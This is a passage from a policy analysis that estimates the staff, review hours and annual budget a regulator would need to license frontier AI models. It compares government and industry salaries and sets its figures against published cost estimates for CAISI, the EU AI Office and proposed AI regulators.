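The estimates below assume a case covers four kinds of danger: sabotage by the model, automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and cyberattacks.

The low figure is **400 hours**, or about 100 for each danger. The figure for each danger is slightly less than the lower guess for METR's sabotage review because the four reviews would share some reading. 400 hours allows for a careful desk review with very little testing.

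The middle estimate is **1,500 hours** per safety case. For a new model, the regulator spends 1,100 hours on the most worrying danger, examining it as thoroughly as METR examined AI research at Anthropic, and 300 hours on each of the other three, for a total of 2,000 hours. A major update takes half as long, and the middle caseload contains equal numbers of new models and updates, so the average is 1,500 hours.

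The high figure is **5,000 hours**. The regulator spends 1,100 hours on each of the four dangers and 600 on combining the findings and defending the decision. The figure includes no time saved by drawing on earlier cases.

| Step | Main skills | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | case officer, lawyer | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Reading the argument | AI researchers, risk analysts | 100 | 180 | 400 |
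| Checking evidence | statisticians, subject specialists | 100 | 350 | 1,300 |
| Repeating or extending tests | AI engineers, biologists, security experts | 40 | 550 | 2,200 |
| Questions to the developer | lead reviewer, specialists | 50 | 150 | 400 |
| Peer review | senior reviewers from outside the team | 30 | 100 | 260 |
| Decision document | lead reviewer, lawyer | 70 | 150 | 400 |
| **Total** | | **400** | **1,500** | **5,000** |

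Nobody has measured how the hours divide between steps, so the split here is a judgement. Testing and checking evidence account for 60% of the middle figure and 70% of the high one, so the total depends mainly on how far the regulator trusts what the developer submits. The middle figure is the most reasonable for planning while developers can still argue that their models are too weak to do serious harm. Once they can't, the high figure becomes more realistic.

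The low estimate of hours per case should not be combined with the low caseload, in which each developer submits one safety case a year for the whole company, because a company-wide case could easily need the full 5,000 hours. METR considers periodic assessments of this kind much more promising for catching misbehaving models than a separate review of each model at release.

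## What does a reviewer cost, and what total do the inputs give?

AI developers want to hire many of the same people who could review a safety case, and they pay much more than governments do. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Apply on USAJobs* offered a CAISI AI research scientist $120,579 to $195,200 a year in December 2025. By February 2026, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* offered $121,785 to $197,200 for a similar post. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement of September 2026 puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in that office's job postings in 2025, and staff pay very little tax on those salaries.

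The close equivalent of a reviewer at a company is a research engineer on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, who builds and tests autonomous AI systems to find out what they can do. The job listing, *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, offers $320,000 to $850,000.

| Employer | Advertised salary | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | n/a | $55,000 to $120,000 |
| UK AISI | £65,000 to £145,000 | about $88,000 to $196,000 |
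| CAISI | $121,785 to $197,200 | $121,785 to $197,200 |
| Anthropic | $320,000 to $850,000 | $320,000 to $850,000 |

Anthropic's lowest salary for this job is about 60% higher than the highest at CAISI or UK AISI. The gap in total pay is probably wider, because AI companies also give their staff shares. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic's compensation cost averaged $106,920 per employee per month, or almost $1.3 million a year. That average covers all staff, not just safety researchers.

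### Pay caps and exceptions

The top of CAISI's December pay range was the top of the main US federal pay scale for Washington in 2025. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has estimated the cost of an expanded CAISI, notes that agencies can pay senior researchers more through special scales for scientists and other senior experts.

Agencies can also apply for "critical position pay", which they have used sparingly. In August, the director of the federal personnel office announced looser rules in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026). An agency can now request salaries of up to $253,100 under the ordinary procedure, and the personnel office can approve higher ones. But the law allows only 800 such posts across the government at any one time. President Trump has already approved up to 400 of them, at up to $400,000 each, for programmes on national security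 and investment. If those programmes fill all 400, every other agency will have to share the remaining 400. An agency must also show that each person is exceptionally well qualified, and it can later withdraw the extra pay.

UK AISI pays its staff a civil-service base salary plus a technical allowance. At the most senior level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, almost half of the £145,000 salary. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension, which adds about £21,600. These jobs are outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff.

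The EU has less room to adjust pay. The Commission hires many AI Office specialists as contract staff in a grade called Function Group IV. A vacancy for a financial administrator at the Commission's Joint Research Centre lists basic pay of €4,449 to €6,445 a month from July 2025 for this grade, which also applies to people who test AI models. Family circumstances can affect take-home pay more than experience does. *The AI Office is hiring*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives worked examples for the 2024 recruitment in which take-home pay is about €4,180 a month with two years of experience and €4,670 with more than five. Someone with more than five years of experience and two young children would take home €6,170. The European Commission (2025) also advertised some AI Office posts on a separate scale for temporary officials, grades AD5 to AD12, which gives it more scope to reward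 seniority.

### Hiring and keeping staff

There is good evidence that governments struggle to fill these jobs. NIST used emergency-style hiring powers to recruit a specialist to test biological AI models, citing a "severe shortage of candidates". Transformer reported that hiring at the EU AI Office took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn.

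Low pay is only part of the hiring problem. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance nationalities, while UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. UK AISI's top salary is about the same as CAISI's, yet it has recruited senior people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, attributes this to its freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two AI Office employees moved to UK AISI in 2025.

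Retention looks even weaker at CAISI, which the US government has since renamed CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center's new director lost the job within days in April 2026, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. Other staff have also left. Even very high pay does not guarantee that people stay. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

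Short contracts add to turnover. NIST can extend the biology post for up to four years. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists contracts of one year, extendable to six in total. If reviewers stay for four years on average, a team of 30 must replace seven or eight people a year. If each replacement takes six months to arrive, the team loses almost four person-years of work annually, about 12% of its capacity. It also loses people who know a developer's earlier safety cases, which slows the next review.

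### All-in cost

The Institute for Progress multiplies salary by 1.8 to cover benefits, premises and support, based on the ratio of internal operating costs to salaries in NIST's 2025 budget. An employee with a salary of $195,200 therefore costs about $350,000 in total. The institute uses this figure for all staff, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical staff.

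The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US nuclear reactors, provides a useful check. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets an hourly fee of $337 to recover the full cost of a reviewer's time. The fee is based on $788.9 million of costs and 1,582 full-time equivalents doing the agency's direct work, such as reviewing applications and inspecting plants, which comes to about $499,000 per full-time equivalent. Only $228,000 of that is the person's own salary and benefits. Another $73,000 supports the programmes they work on, and $197,000 pays for central functions.

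The nuclear figure of $499,000 is higher partly because it includes a share of support staff's pay for each person who does the direct work. The $350,000 figure covers one employee. The scenarios below add support staff separately, so they start from $350,000 to avoid counting those staff twice.

### Computing and outside contracts

No one appears to have published a price for a full set of safety tests on a current frontier model, or a series showing how that price has changed. The Firefox test that Bogaart and colleagues described gives a rough starting point, since each working attack cost about $1,000. At $1,000 an attempt, giving a model 50 difficult tasks and five attempts at each would cost $250,000. Simple question-and-answer tests would cost far less, but a closed frontier model could cost more to run than the open-weight model in the Firefox test.

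The cost of repeating an old test has probably fallen quickly, because the price of a given level of AI performance is falling. But stronger models need harder tests, and attempting a task that takes a person several days uses more computing than answering a short question. Evaluators must also try different tools and prompts to find out the most a model can do. The Institute for Progress seems optimistic in expecting some tests to last many years before they need major updates, since its own report opens with two models whose jump in cyberattack ability caught the government unprepared.

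Developers sometimes cover part of the cost by giving evaluators free access to their models. A regulator could require this by law, though it would still need its own computers for classified tests and for models whose weights are public.

In its CAISI budget, the Institute for Progress sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, and outside contracts at 10%. Contracts pay for experts an agency needs only occasionally, such as a specialist in one kind of pathogen. The scenarios use the 10% figure for contracts but price computing per case, because a regulator with more models to test needs more computing even if its staff stays the same size.

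These figures exclude the cost of building a secure facility. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that setting up an enlarged CAISI with high-security computing would cost $155 million to $275 million. That could exceed several years of a small regulator's running costs.

### The workload formula

The calculation has three steps:

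- **Reviewers** = cases a year × hours per case ÷ productive hours per person.
- **Total staff** = reviewers + continuing supervision + fixed teams + support staff.
- **Annual budget** = total staff × all-in cost + computing + outside contracts.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects 1,481 productive hours a year from each person doing direct work, or about 71% of the 2,080 hours in a year of 40-hour weeks. The figure fell from 1,507 the year before, mainly because staff took more leave and attended more training. AI reviewers may need even more training to keep up with their subject, but this would have little effect on the total. At 1,200 productive hours each, the middle scenario would need about seven more reviewers.

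There is less evidence on continuing supervision. The high figure of six people per developer is based on the six METR employees with access to Anthropic's internal tools, though they may not all work there full time. The low scenario assumes two people and the middle scenario four, perhaps two for the developer's models and safeguards, one for its security, and one for incidents and licence conditions.

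The fixed teams are needed however many applications arrive. In the middle scenario they have 45 people: 20 on legal work and enforcement, 10 on guidance and thresholds, and 15 on incidents and the search for unlicensed models. These numbers are judgements, but the AI Office's latest recruitment suggests that a regulator also needs non-technical staff, since the roughly 40 posts planned for 2027 include legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals.

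The Institute for Progress uses one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, in line with UK AISI and METR. The middle and high scenarios use one for every six people in the other teams, and the low scenario uses one for every ten. A regulator may need more support staff because it has to keep formal records and handle confidential documents from rival companies.

### Three scenarios

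The scenarios are illustrations based on the caseloads and hours already estimated, not forecasts or published budgets. The low scenario uses 1,500 hours per case instead of 400 because its cases cover whole companies, and even 1,500 hours is optimistic.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Cases a year | 10 | 30 | 150 |
| Hours per case | 1,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
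| **Reviewers** | 10 | 30 | 506 |
| Continuing supervision | 10 | 40 | 180 |
| Law, guidance and incidents | 20 | 45 | 100 |
| Support staff | 4 | 19 | 131 |
| **Total staff (FTEs)** | 44 | 134 | 917 |
| All-in cost per person | $285,000 | $350,000 | $455,000 |
| Staff cost | $12.5 million | $46.9 million | $417.2 million |
| Computing | $1.0 million | $7.5 million | $150.0 million |
| Outside contracts | $1.3 million | $4.7 million | $41.7 million |
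| **Annual budget** | **$15 million** | **$59 million** | **$609 million** |

The low estimate of a reviewer's all-in cost is 1.8 times the midpoint of CAISI's December salary range. The high estimate is 1.8 times $253,100, the most an agency can request under the ordinary procedure for critical position pay. Computing costs $100,000 per case in the low scenario, $250,000 in the middle one and $1 million in the high one.

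The full arithmetic for the middle scenario is:

1. Thirty cases at 1,500 hours each take 45,000 hours. Dividing by 1,481 gives 30.4, or about 30 reviewers.
2. Ten developers with four supervision staff each need 40 people.
3. The fixed teams add 45 people, which brings the number to 115.
4. One support employee for every six of them adds 19, for a total of 134.
5. At $350,000 each, 134 people cost $46.9 million.
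6. Thirty cases at $250,000 each need $7.5 million of computing.
7. Outside contracts, at 10% of staff cost, add $4.7 million.
8. The total is $59.1 million a year.

If each of the 115 people who don't work in support cost $499,000, as at the nuclear regulator, the total would rise to about $71 million. Both totals are small compared with the industry's spending. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $59 million on its employees in a little over three days.

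The high scenario costs about 40 times as much as the low one, which is too wide a range to set a budget by. The high scenario assumes that each of a model's three approvals takes 5,000 hours. If the second and third each took half as long as the first, the regulator would need about 338 reviewers instead of 506.

The low scenario's staffing estimate is also sensitive to the hours each case takes. If each of its ten company-wide cases took 5,000 hours, it would need 34 reviewers, more than the middle scenario needs for 30 cases. Licensing companies instead of models may therefore save little review work.

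### Which input matters most?

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest of the middle scenario alone. The starting point is $59 million.

| Input | Range tried | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 10 to 150 | $45 million to $144 million |
| Covered developers | 5 to 30 | $50 million to $95 million |
| Hours per case | 400 to 5,000 | $49 million to $91 million |
| Staff in fixed teams | 20 to 100 | $48 million to $84 million |
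| Computing per case | $100,000 to $1 million | $55 million to $82 million |
| All-in cost per person | $285,000 to $455,000 | $50 million to $75 million |
| Supervision staff per developer | 2 to 6 | $50 million to $68 million |

The number of cases affects the total most, mainly because it is so uncertain. Its high estimate is five times its middle estimate, while the high estimate of the all-in cost is only 1.3 times the middle. An equal percentage increase in the all-in cost would matter more, since doubling it would raise the budget by 87%, compared with 36% for doubling the number of cases. The legislature can largely settle the number of cases when it writes the law, by choosing the threshold and deciding which updates need approval.

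Doubling the hours per case doubles the number of reviewers but raises the budget by only 23%, to about $73 million, because reviewers are fewer than a quarter of the staff. Most of the other staff are the 85 people in supervision and the fixed teams, and the evidence for those headcounts is the weakest. The middle estimate is therefore more open to challenge on them than on whether a case takes 1,200 hours or 1,800.

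The regulator could also afford higher pay for the jobs that are hardest to fill. The bottom of Anthropic's range, $320,000, implies an all-in cost of about $576,000 per person. Hiring the 70 reviewers and supervision staff at that salary would add about $16 million a year, and probably less, because office costs don't rise with salary. The obstacle is mostly legal. Those 70 people would take more than a sixth of the 400 critical-pay posts left for other agencies, and their salaries would need approval to exceed the usual limit. A law creating the regulator could instead give it a separate pay scale. Higher pay seems a better use of money than extra reviewers who lack the skills to find what a safety case has left out.

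### When several developers submit at once

The 30 reviewers in the middle scenario are enough only if cases arrive evenly through the year. Suppose six developers each submit a new model at the start of the same quarter, and the regulator has three months to decide. These six cases need 2,000 hours each, or 12,000 hours in total. The other 24 cases arrive evenly over the year and need 8,250 hours a quarter, so the regulator has 20,250 hours of work to do in three months.

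One reviewer has about 370 productive hours in a quarter, so 30 reviewers have about 11,100. Meeting the deadline would take 55 reviewers, almost twice the number calculated from the annual average. If the regulator has only 30, it ends the quarter more than 9,000 hours behind. With fewer than 2,900 spare hours in each later quarter, it needs over nine months to catch up, even if no other group of applications arrives together.

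The regulator could borrow 25 of its 40 supervision staff, who already know the developers. But that would stop most of its supervision just as several powerful new models were about to be released. Outside contractors could help with testing if they had security clearance and no recent ties to the developers.

A regulator may have enough staff in total but too few in one speciality. If reviewing each new model for chemical and biological weapons risks takes 300 hours, six models in a quarter would take 1,800. Four reviewers with that expertise have about 1,480 hours a quarter. Spare AI engineers could not make up the difference, so the regulator would have to add a fifth specialist, decide late or accept a weaker review.

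## What have published estimates concluded?

Several published figures can be used to check the middle scenario's 134 staff and $59 million a year. Most of them are for something other than a frontier AI licensing regulator, such as a testing centre, a supervisor with no approval step or a regulator for the whole AI market, so the totals mean little unless the duties they cover are also stated.

### The cost of an expanded CAISI

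The most detailed costing comes from the Institute for Progress. Its analysts listed the jobs that the Trump administration had given CAISI, mainly in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and sorted them into four workstreams. They estimated the staff and computing needed after talking to people at leading evaluation organisations and looking at staffing at peers such as UK AISI. They estimated that a limited centre, which would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year, and that an equipped centre, which could do everything on the list, would cost $84 million a year. CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year.

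Developing evaluations and standards is the equipped centre's largest workstream, at $24.6 million. Staff would build tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hidden backdoors in foreign models, and write standards for things like secure government data centres. The analysts kept this team fairly small. They expected other agencies to share the work on chemical, biological and nuclear tests, and assigned few people to tests of general ability because industry already does those well. They noted that research on backdoors and adversarial attacks could use many more staff because the problem is unsolved. Most of the building would happen early, and the engineers could then move to other work.

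Monitoring AI and running the tests would cost $13.7 million. The work is slow because staff have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem or failed only because the question was flawed. The same group would study foreign AI with the intelligence agencies and help set up a centre where banks and utilities report AI-enabled attacks.

Another $10.2 million would go on sharing findings, representing the United States in international standards bodies and working with industry. The smallest workstream, at $3.5 million, would bring AI researchers into government and let CAISI work with DARPA, the military research agency. The limited centre would have no capacity to work with DARPA.

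The workstream costs are probably headcounts multiplied by the institute's flat all-in rate of $351,360 per employee, since dividing each cost by that rate gives almost exactly 10, 70, 39 and 29 people. Working back from the full $84 million gives about 184 staff, and the $26 million centre would have about 57.

| Part of the equipped centre | Annual cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
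| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership, operations and support | about $12.6 million | 36 |
| Other overhead (10% of staff cost) | about $6.5 million | n/a |
| Contracts and grants (10% of staff cost and overhead) | about $7.1 million | n/a |
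| Computing (8% of staff cost and overhead) | about $5.7 million | n/a |
| **Total** | **$84 million** | **184** |

The four workstream costs, the percentages and the total are the institute's own. The headcounts and the costs marked "about" are derived from them.

The budget line for leadership and support doesn't quite fit the published method. At the institute's ratio of one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, the 148 people in the workstreams would need 15 to 25, for a total cost of $74 million to $79 million. Reaching $84 million takes about 36 support workers, or one for every four technical staff. The analysts may have counted leadership or briefing staff on top of the ratio. The implied headcount is between 163 and 184, depending on whether one relies on the published ratio or the published total. The analysts also describe the $84 million inconsistently, as the least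 CAISI would need in the summary and as a maximum in the appendix.

The institute adds that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on its AI institute, UK AISI, as a share of the government's budget. That figure depends heavily on what each budget includes. UK AISI began with £100 million, as Transformer reports. Even if all of that were for one year, it would be about 0.008% of total British public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion. The same share of roughly $7 trillion in US federal spending is about $540 million. To reach $850 million, the analysts must have used a larger budget for UK AISI or a narrower measure of British spending.

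The $850 million is based on a share of the budget, so it is a better measure of political priority than of workload. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes about the same effort in London as in Washington, and the American government's larger budget doesn't create more frontier developers.

### What CAISI's costing leaves out

The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of an advisory centre. The centre would test companies' closed models only if it had agreements with those companies, and none of its four workstreams includes licensing decisions, court cases or continuing supervision.

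The middle scenario has ten people working on guidance and thresholds but nobody to build new tests, while the equipped CAISI has about 70 people developing tests and standards. The scenario's $59 million regulator would therefore depend on CAISI or another body for its tests. If it had to employ 70 such people itself, with support staff and contracts in the usual proportions, its budget would rise by about $32 million, to roughly $90 million.

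Congress could instead give CAISI the licensing powers. The middle scenario has 85 people in supervision, law, guidance and incident work, and the CAISI costing covers only a little of that work. With support staff and contracts, they would add about $38 million to the equipped centre's $84 million, for a total of about $122 million. That total assumes the existing testers could also spend 45,000 hours a year reviewing safety cases, which seems unlikely because they would already have a full programme. Hiring 30 separate reviewers would bring the total to about $136 million, excluding any extra computing.

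A licensing regulator could save some money by leaving most of the international standards work and outreach to other parts of government. On the institute's figures, the 29 people for this work cost $10.2 million before support and overhead, so dropping them would not lower the overall estimate much.

### California's proposed AI Safety Commission

The California Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, has estimated the cost of a body with powers much closer to licensing. Its *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) examines a proposed ballot initiative that would create a California AI Safety Commission, with seven appointed members, an executive director and staff. The office estimated that setting up and running the commission would cost "tens of millions of dollars annually".

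The commission would have a long list of duties:

- Register frontier AI companies and decide each year which ones it regulates.
- Review their plans for preventing harm, and issue, change or revoke annual certifications.
- Set criteria for "capability expansions", review companies' notices of them, and delay them in limited circumstances.
- Issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm.
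- Carry out investigations and audits, and certify independent evaluators.
- Write the detailed regulations and collect the fees.

The annual certification resembles a licence for the company, but the rules for new capabilities are weaker. A company would give notice, and the commission could hold it back only in some cases, so a missed deadline would probably favour the company. However, the plans would have to cover job losses as well as safety and loss of control, so the commission would need labour economists, whom a regulator concerned only with catastrophic risk would not need.

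The joint estimate by the California Legislative Analyst's Office and the state's Director of Finance gives no headcount or cost per employee. The two offices warn that the cost depends on how many companies the commission regulates, how it uses its powers, how companies respond, and how much of the measure survives in court. The number of companies is particularly hard to predict because the commission would set the capability threshold itself.

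"Tens of millions" could mean $20 million or $90 million. That is consistent with the middle scenario, but also with most of its variations. Changing the number of developers from 5 to 30, for example, raises the budget only from $50 million to $95 million. The estimate is better evidence against the high scenario of $609 million than for the middle one. Even the evidence against the high scenario is limited, because that scenario has 30 developers and 150 cases a year, and the state's fiscal officials may have had a much smaller caseload in mind.

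The analysts did consider legal costs, which most other estimates neglect. They expected more work for the state's Department of Justice and the courts, which would have to enforce penalties, defend the commission's decisions and deal with private lawsuits. Companies and executives would presumably hire very good lawyers, because the penalties could be severe. The commission could fine a company up to 20% of its California-derived revenue for some violations, and executives could face personal penalties of up to $1 million each and, for certain wilful conduct, two to six years in prison.

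The initiative would fund the commission by charging companies a registration fee and then an annual fee of up to 0.5% of their California-derived revenue or, in some cases, a fee based on their research spending in the state. At the full 0.5%, regulated companies would need a combined $11.8 billion or so of California-derived revenue to raise $59 million. If the registration fees were too small to get the commission started, the state could lend it up to $10 million, enough to employ about 28 people for a year at $350,000 each. The commission might therefore have to make its most important early decisions, including whom to regulate, before it could afford its full staff.

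The fiscal review dates from January 2026, when the measure was still proposed for the ballot. Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier AI safety, would have created a related body, the Frontier Model Division, within the state's technology department. Legislators removed the division before the final vote, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The US Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost after a full committee has approved it. A proposal such as the Sanders and Casar bill can therefore be debated for months before the office has to produce an estimate.

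### European estimates of staff

The public debate in Brussels has been mostly about headcount. Since August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order corrective measures, including withdrawal from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This work is much like continuing supervision under a licence.

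Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the think tank Pour Demain found the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement ahead. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The whole Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including just over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Meeting the recommendation would clearly require a large expansion, though perhaps not a fourfold one, because other units also work on general-purpose models.

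The Office can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, but they would not easily make up the shortfall. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the Office's own team. This is a reason to doubt any estimate that assumes a regulator can keep its permanent staff small by hiring outside experts when needed.

Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, had earlier asked for more staff. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) called for more than 200 by the end of 2025 in the two AI Office units that he wanted to implement the rules. The Office then had about 85 staff, of whom around 30 worked specifically on the Act. Voss expected most of the new capacity to go to supervising the most advanced models, which requires knowledge of every systemic risk as well as of the law and the market.

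Voss argued for 200 staff mainly by comparison. The Commission had promised 200 people to enforce the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, and Voss wanted equal ambition for AI. UK AISI also seemed to have more than 150 staff with no law to enforce. This is a reasonable political argument, but neither comparison shows how much work an AI regulator would have. The platform team deals with social networks and online shops, and UK AISI does a good deal of research that a regulator could leave to others. The Commission evidently didn't accept the target, since the entire AI Office still had well under 200 people in 2026.

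Transformer also used the figure of 160 in 2025, when it suggested that an AI Office with that many staff might be too small. Its figure covered everyone in the office, whereas Pour Demain's covered only those who would supervise general-purpose models.

### The Commission's own estimate

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the AI Act, estimates that the AI Office would need 53 full-time-equivalent staff to take over supervision of certain AI systems from national authorities and run a "sandbox" in which companies can test systems under official oversight. The Commission planned to move 15 from existing work and hire 38. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people.

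These posts are in addition to those needed for the rules on general-purpose models. They cover products such as a chatbot built by the same company that made the underlying model, and AI systems within very large platforms and search engines. The AI Office would also have to assess some of these systems before they could go on sale. This assessment is the part closest to licensing, but it concerns the finished product and the risks listed in the AI Act, and may have little to do with catastrophic misuse of a frontier model.

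The costs are low by American standards. The 53 posts and related expenses come to about €7.7 million in 2027, or €146,000 per person. Most of the staff would be contract employees or experts on loan from national governments, who cost about €101,000 each on average, compared with €188,000 for a permanent official. At €146,000 per person, Pour Demain's 160 people would cost about €23 million ($28 million) a year, less than half the cost of the middle scenario, which has 26 fewer people.

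Some of the difference is real, because the Commission pays less than CAISI and far less than AI companies. Some of it probably reflects costs the Commission already covers, since 53 people joining a large institution don't need a new legal service or payroll department. The estimate also provides just €500,000 a year in operating money for 2026 and 2027, enough to pay for computing in two of the middle scenario's thirty cases, and nothing for new IT systems.

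It is hard to tell whether 53 people would be enough to examine source code and training data, handle complaints and serious incidents, impose penalties, and work out how to supervise AI agents that act on their own. The Commission planned to use the number of systems in scope as a performance indicator, but it justified the extra posts with a list of tasks and did not say how many reviews it expected each year. It also argued that existing staff were fully occupied and that national authorities would save money, which may well be right but would justify 40 or 80 posts about as well as 53.

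### A central AI regulator for Britain

Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), commissioned by the British government to compare ways of regulating AI, is the oldest of these estimates and has one of the largest headcounts. In one scenario, a new central regulator would keep lists of banned and high-risk systems, handle complaints and check some products before they went on sale. Frontier Economics assumed the regulator would start with 500 employees at about £100,000 each, including running costs such as electricity. That comes to £50 million a year, or roughly $68 million, plus £38 million to set it up.

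The consultants chose 500 as a guide after looking at how many people several other British regulators employed, not by analysing those duties, and the sponsoring department confirmed the figure. They also estimated how many extra staff existing regulators would need if AI were left to them. They assumed that 61 regulators had an average of 500 employees each and would need 1.5% more staff, which gives 458 people. The two estimates are not independent, because both start from the size of existing regulators and the consultants agreed the 1.5% with the same department. At 3%, the second estimate would have been more than 900.

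The study covers the whole AI market, including software for credit scoring or recruitment. It cites more than 1,000 AI firms in Britain, so 500 staff would be about one for every two firms, compared with more than 13 per developer in the middle scenario. Both ratios could be right, because a general AI regulator can check most firms lightly, while a licensing regulator has to closely examine every one of a few companies with very complicated products.

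Frontier Economics then assumed that staff numbers would grow at the same rate as AI revenue. This may be reasonable for a market-wide regulator, since more revenue probably means more products and complaints. It would work badly for frontier licensing, because a developer's revenue can double when more people use the same model. The extra use might need more supervision, but it wouldn't require a second safety case.

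The most useful number in the study may be the £38 million (about $51 million) for setting up the regulator, which government officials based on conversations with other regulators. The middle scenario includes no set-up cost, and including this one would add almost a full year's budget before the regulator reviewed any cases. That sum might not cover the high-security computing that the Federation of American Scientists priced for an enlarged CAISI, and that computing alone could cost several times as much.

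### An international AI body

Proposals for an international regulator raise the same questions on a larger scale. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, reviewed the annual budgets of 20 international organisations and used them to suggest what an AI body would cost, depending on its job:

| Function | Estimated annual cost |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million |
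| Coordinating national policies | $50 million to $500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1 billion to $10 billion |

Enforcing standards is the closest to licensing. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. Curl thinks AI would be harder to police because many more organisations build it, but a body could police only the 40 or so companies able to develop the most capable models. The high scenario covers fewer developers, 30, but its budget of $609 million is above Curl's range.

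Each range spans a factor of ten, so the figures are only a rough guide. Curl acknowledges this, calling existing budgets imperfect proxies. Curl also doubts that money would be the main obstacle to enforcement, because governments may not want to give an international body authority over a technology they consider strategically important. Even well-funded inspectors would be of little use without the right to enter data centres.

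Curl suggests that the body could charge for audits. If 45 companies each paid about $200,000 a year, the fees would raise roughly $10 million, a fifth of the lowest budget for an enforcement body. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fee of $337 an hour, $200,000 buys about 590 hours of review, which is more than the 400 hours assumed for a careful desk review but far fewer than the 1,500 in the middle estimate. That would pay for reading a developer's safety case and asking some questions, but little independent testing.

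### Why the figures differ

| Source and body | Main powers | Staff | Annual budget | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress: limited CAISI | Test and advise | 57* | $26 million | Prices a list of tasks |
| Institute for Progress: equipped CAISI | Test and advise | 184* | $84 million | Prices a list of tasks |
| California Legislative Analyst's Office: AI Safety Commission | Certify companies, fine them, sometimes delay new capabilities | n/a | Tens of millions of dollars | Official judgement from the duties |
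| Pour Demain, reported by Christoph: AI Office staff for general-purpose models | Demand information, evaluate, restrict models | At least 160 by 2030 | €23 million* | Compares projected resources with enforcement needs |
| Voss: two AI Office units | Implement and enforce the AI Act | Over 200 | €29 million* | Compares other enforcement and testing teams |
| European Commission: extra AI Office duties | Supervise certain AI systems, assess some before sale | 53 | €7.7 million in 2027 | Official judgement from the duties |
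| Frontier Economics: central UK regulator | Ban systems, check some before sale | 500 | £50 million*, plus £38 million to set up | Copies the size of other regulators |
| Curl: international enforcement body | Set and enforce standards | n/a | $50 million to $500 million | Copies the budgets of other organisations |

An asterisk marks a derived figure. The euro budgets for Pour Demain and Voss use the Commission's average of €146,000 a person.

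The estimates differ mainly because the bodies do different jobs. The British regulator, which would cover an entire national market, would have almost ten times as many staff as the Commission's extra posts, which cover one set of added duties.

Cost per person also varies so much that comparing budgets is misleading. The equipped CAISI would cost about $457,000 per employee, including overhead, contracts and computing. The British study's figure is about $135,000, at 2023 prices and with no separate allowance for testing frontier models. At that rate, CAISI's annual budget for 184 staff would be about $25 million, less than the Institute for Progress allows for the limited version. Headcounts are a better basis for comparison, although low pay would be a problem if it prevented the regulator from recruiting people who understand the models.

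Three of the headcounts are fairly close together: Pour Demain's 160, the 184 implied for an equipped CAISI, and Voss's 200. The middle scenario's 134 is not far from them. This agreement deserves little weight. Some of it arises because the Institute for Progress and Voss both used UK AISI as a comparison. The middle scenario also takes its cost per employee and its support ratios from the Institute for Progress, so its budget isn't an independent check on the Institute for Progress's budget.

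The task-based estimates deserve the most weight, because a reader can add or remove duties and see how the cost changes. But the Institute for Progress, the two governments' officials and Frontier Economics did not calculate their totals by multiplying the number of safety cases by the hours each one takes. Readers therefore can't use their figures to work out how many more staff a regulator would need if the number of models doubled, or if developers could no longer argue that their models were too weak to be dangerous.

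## What do nuclear and drug regulators spend on each application?

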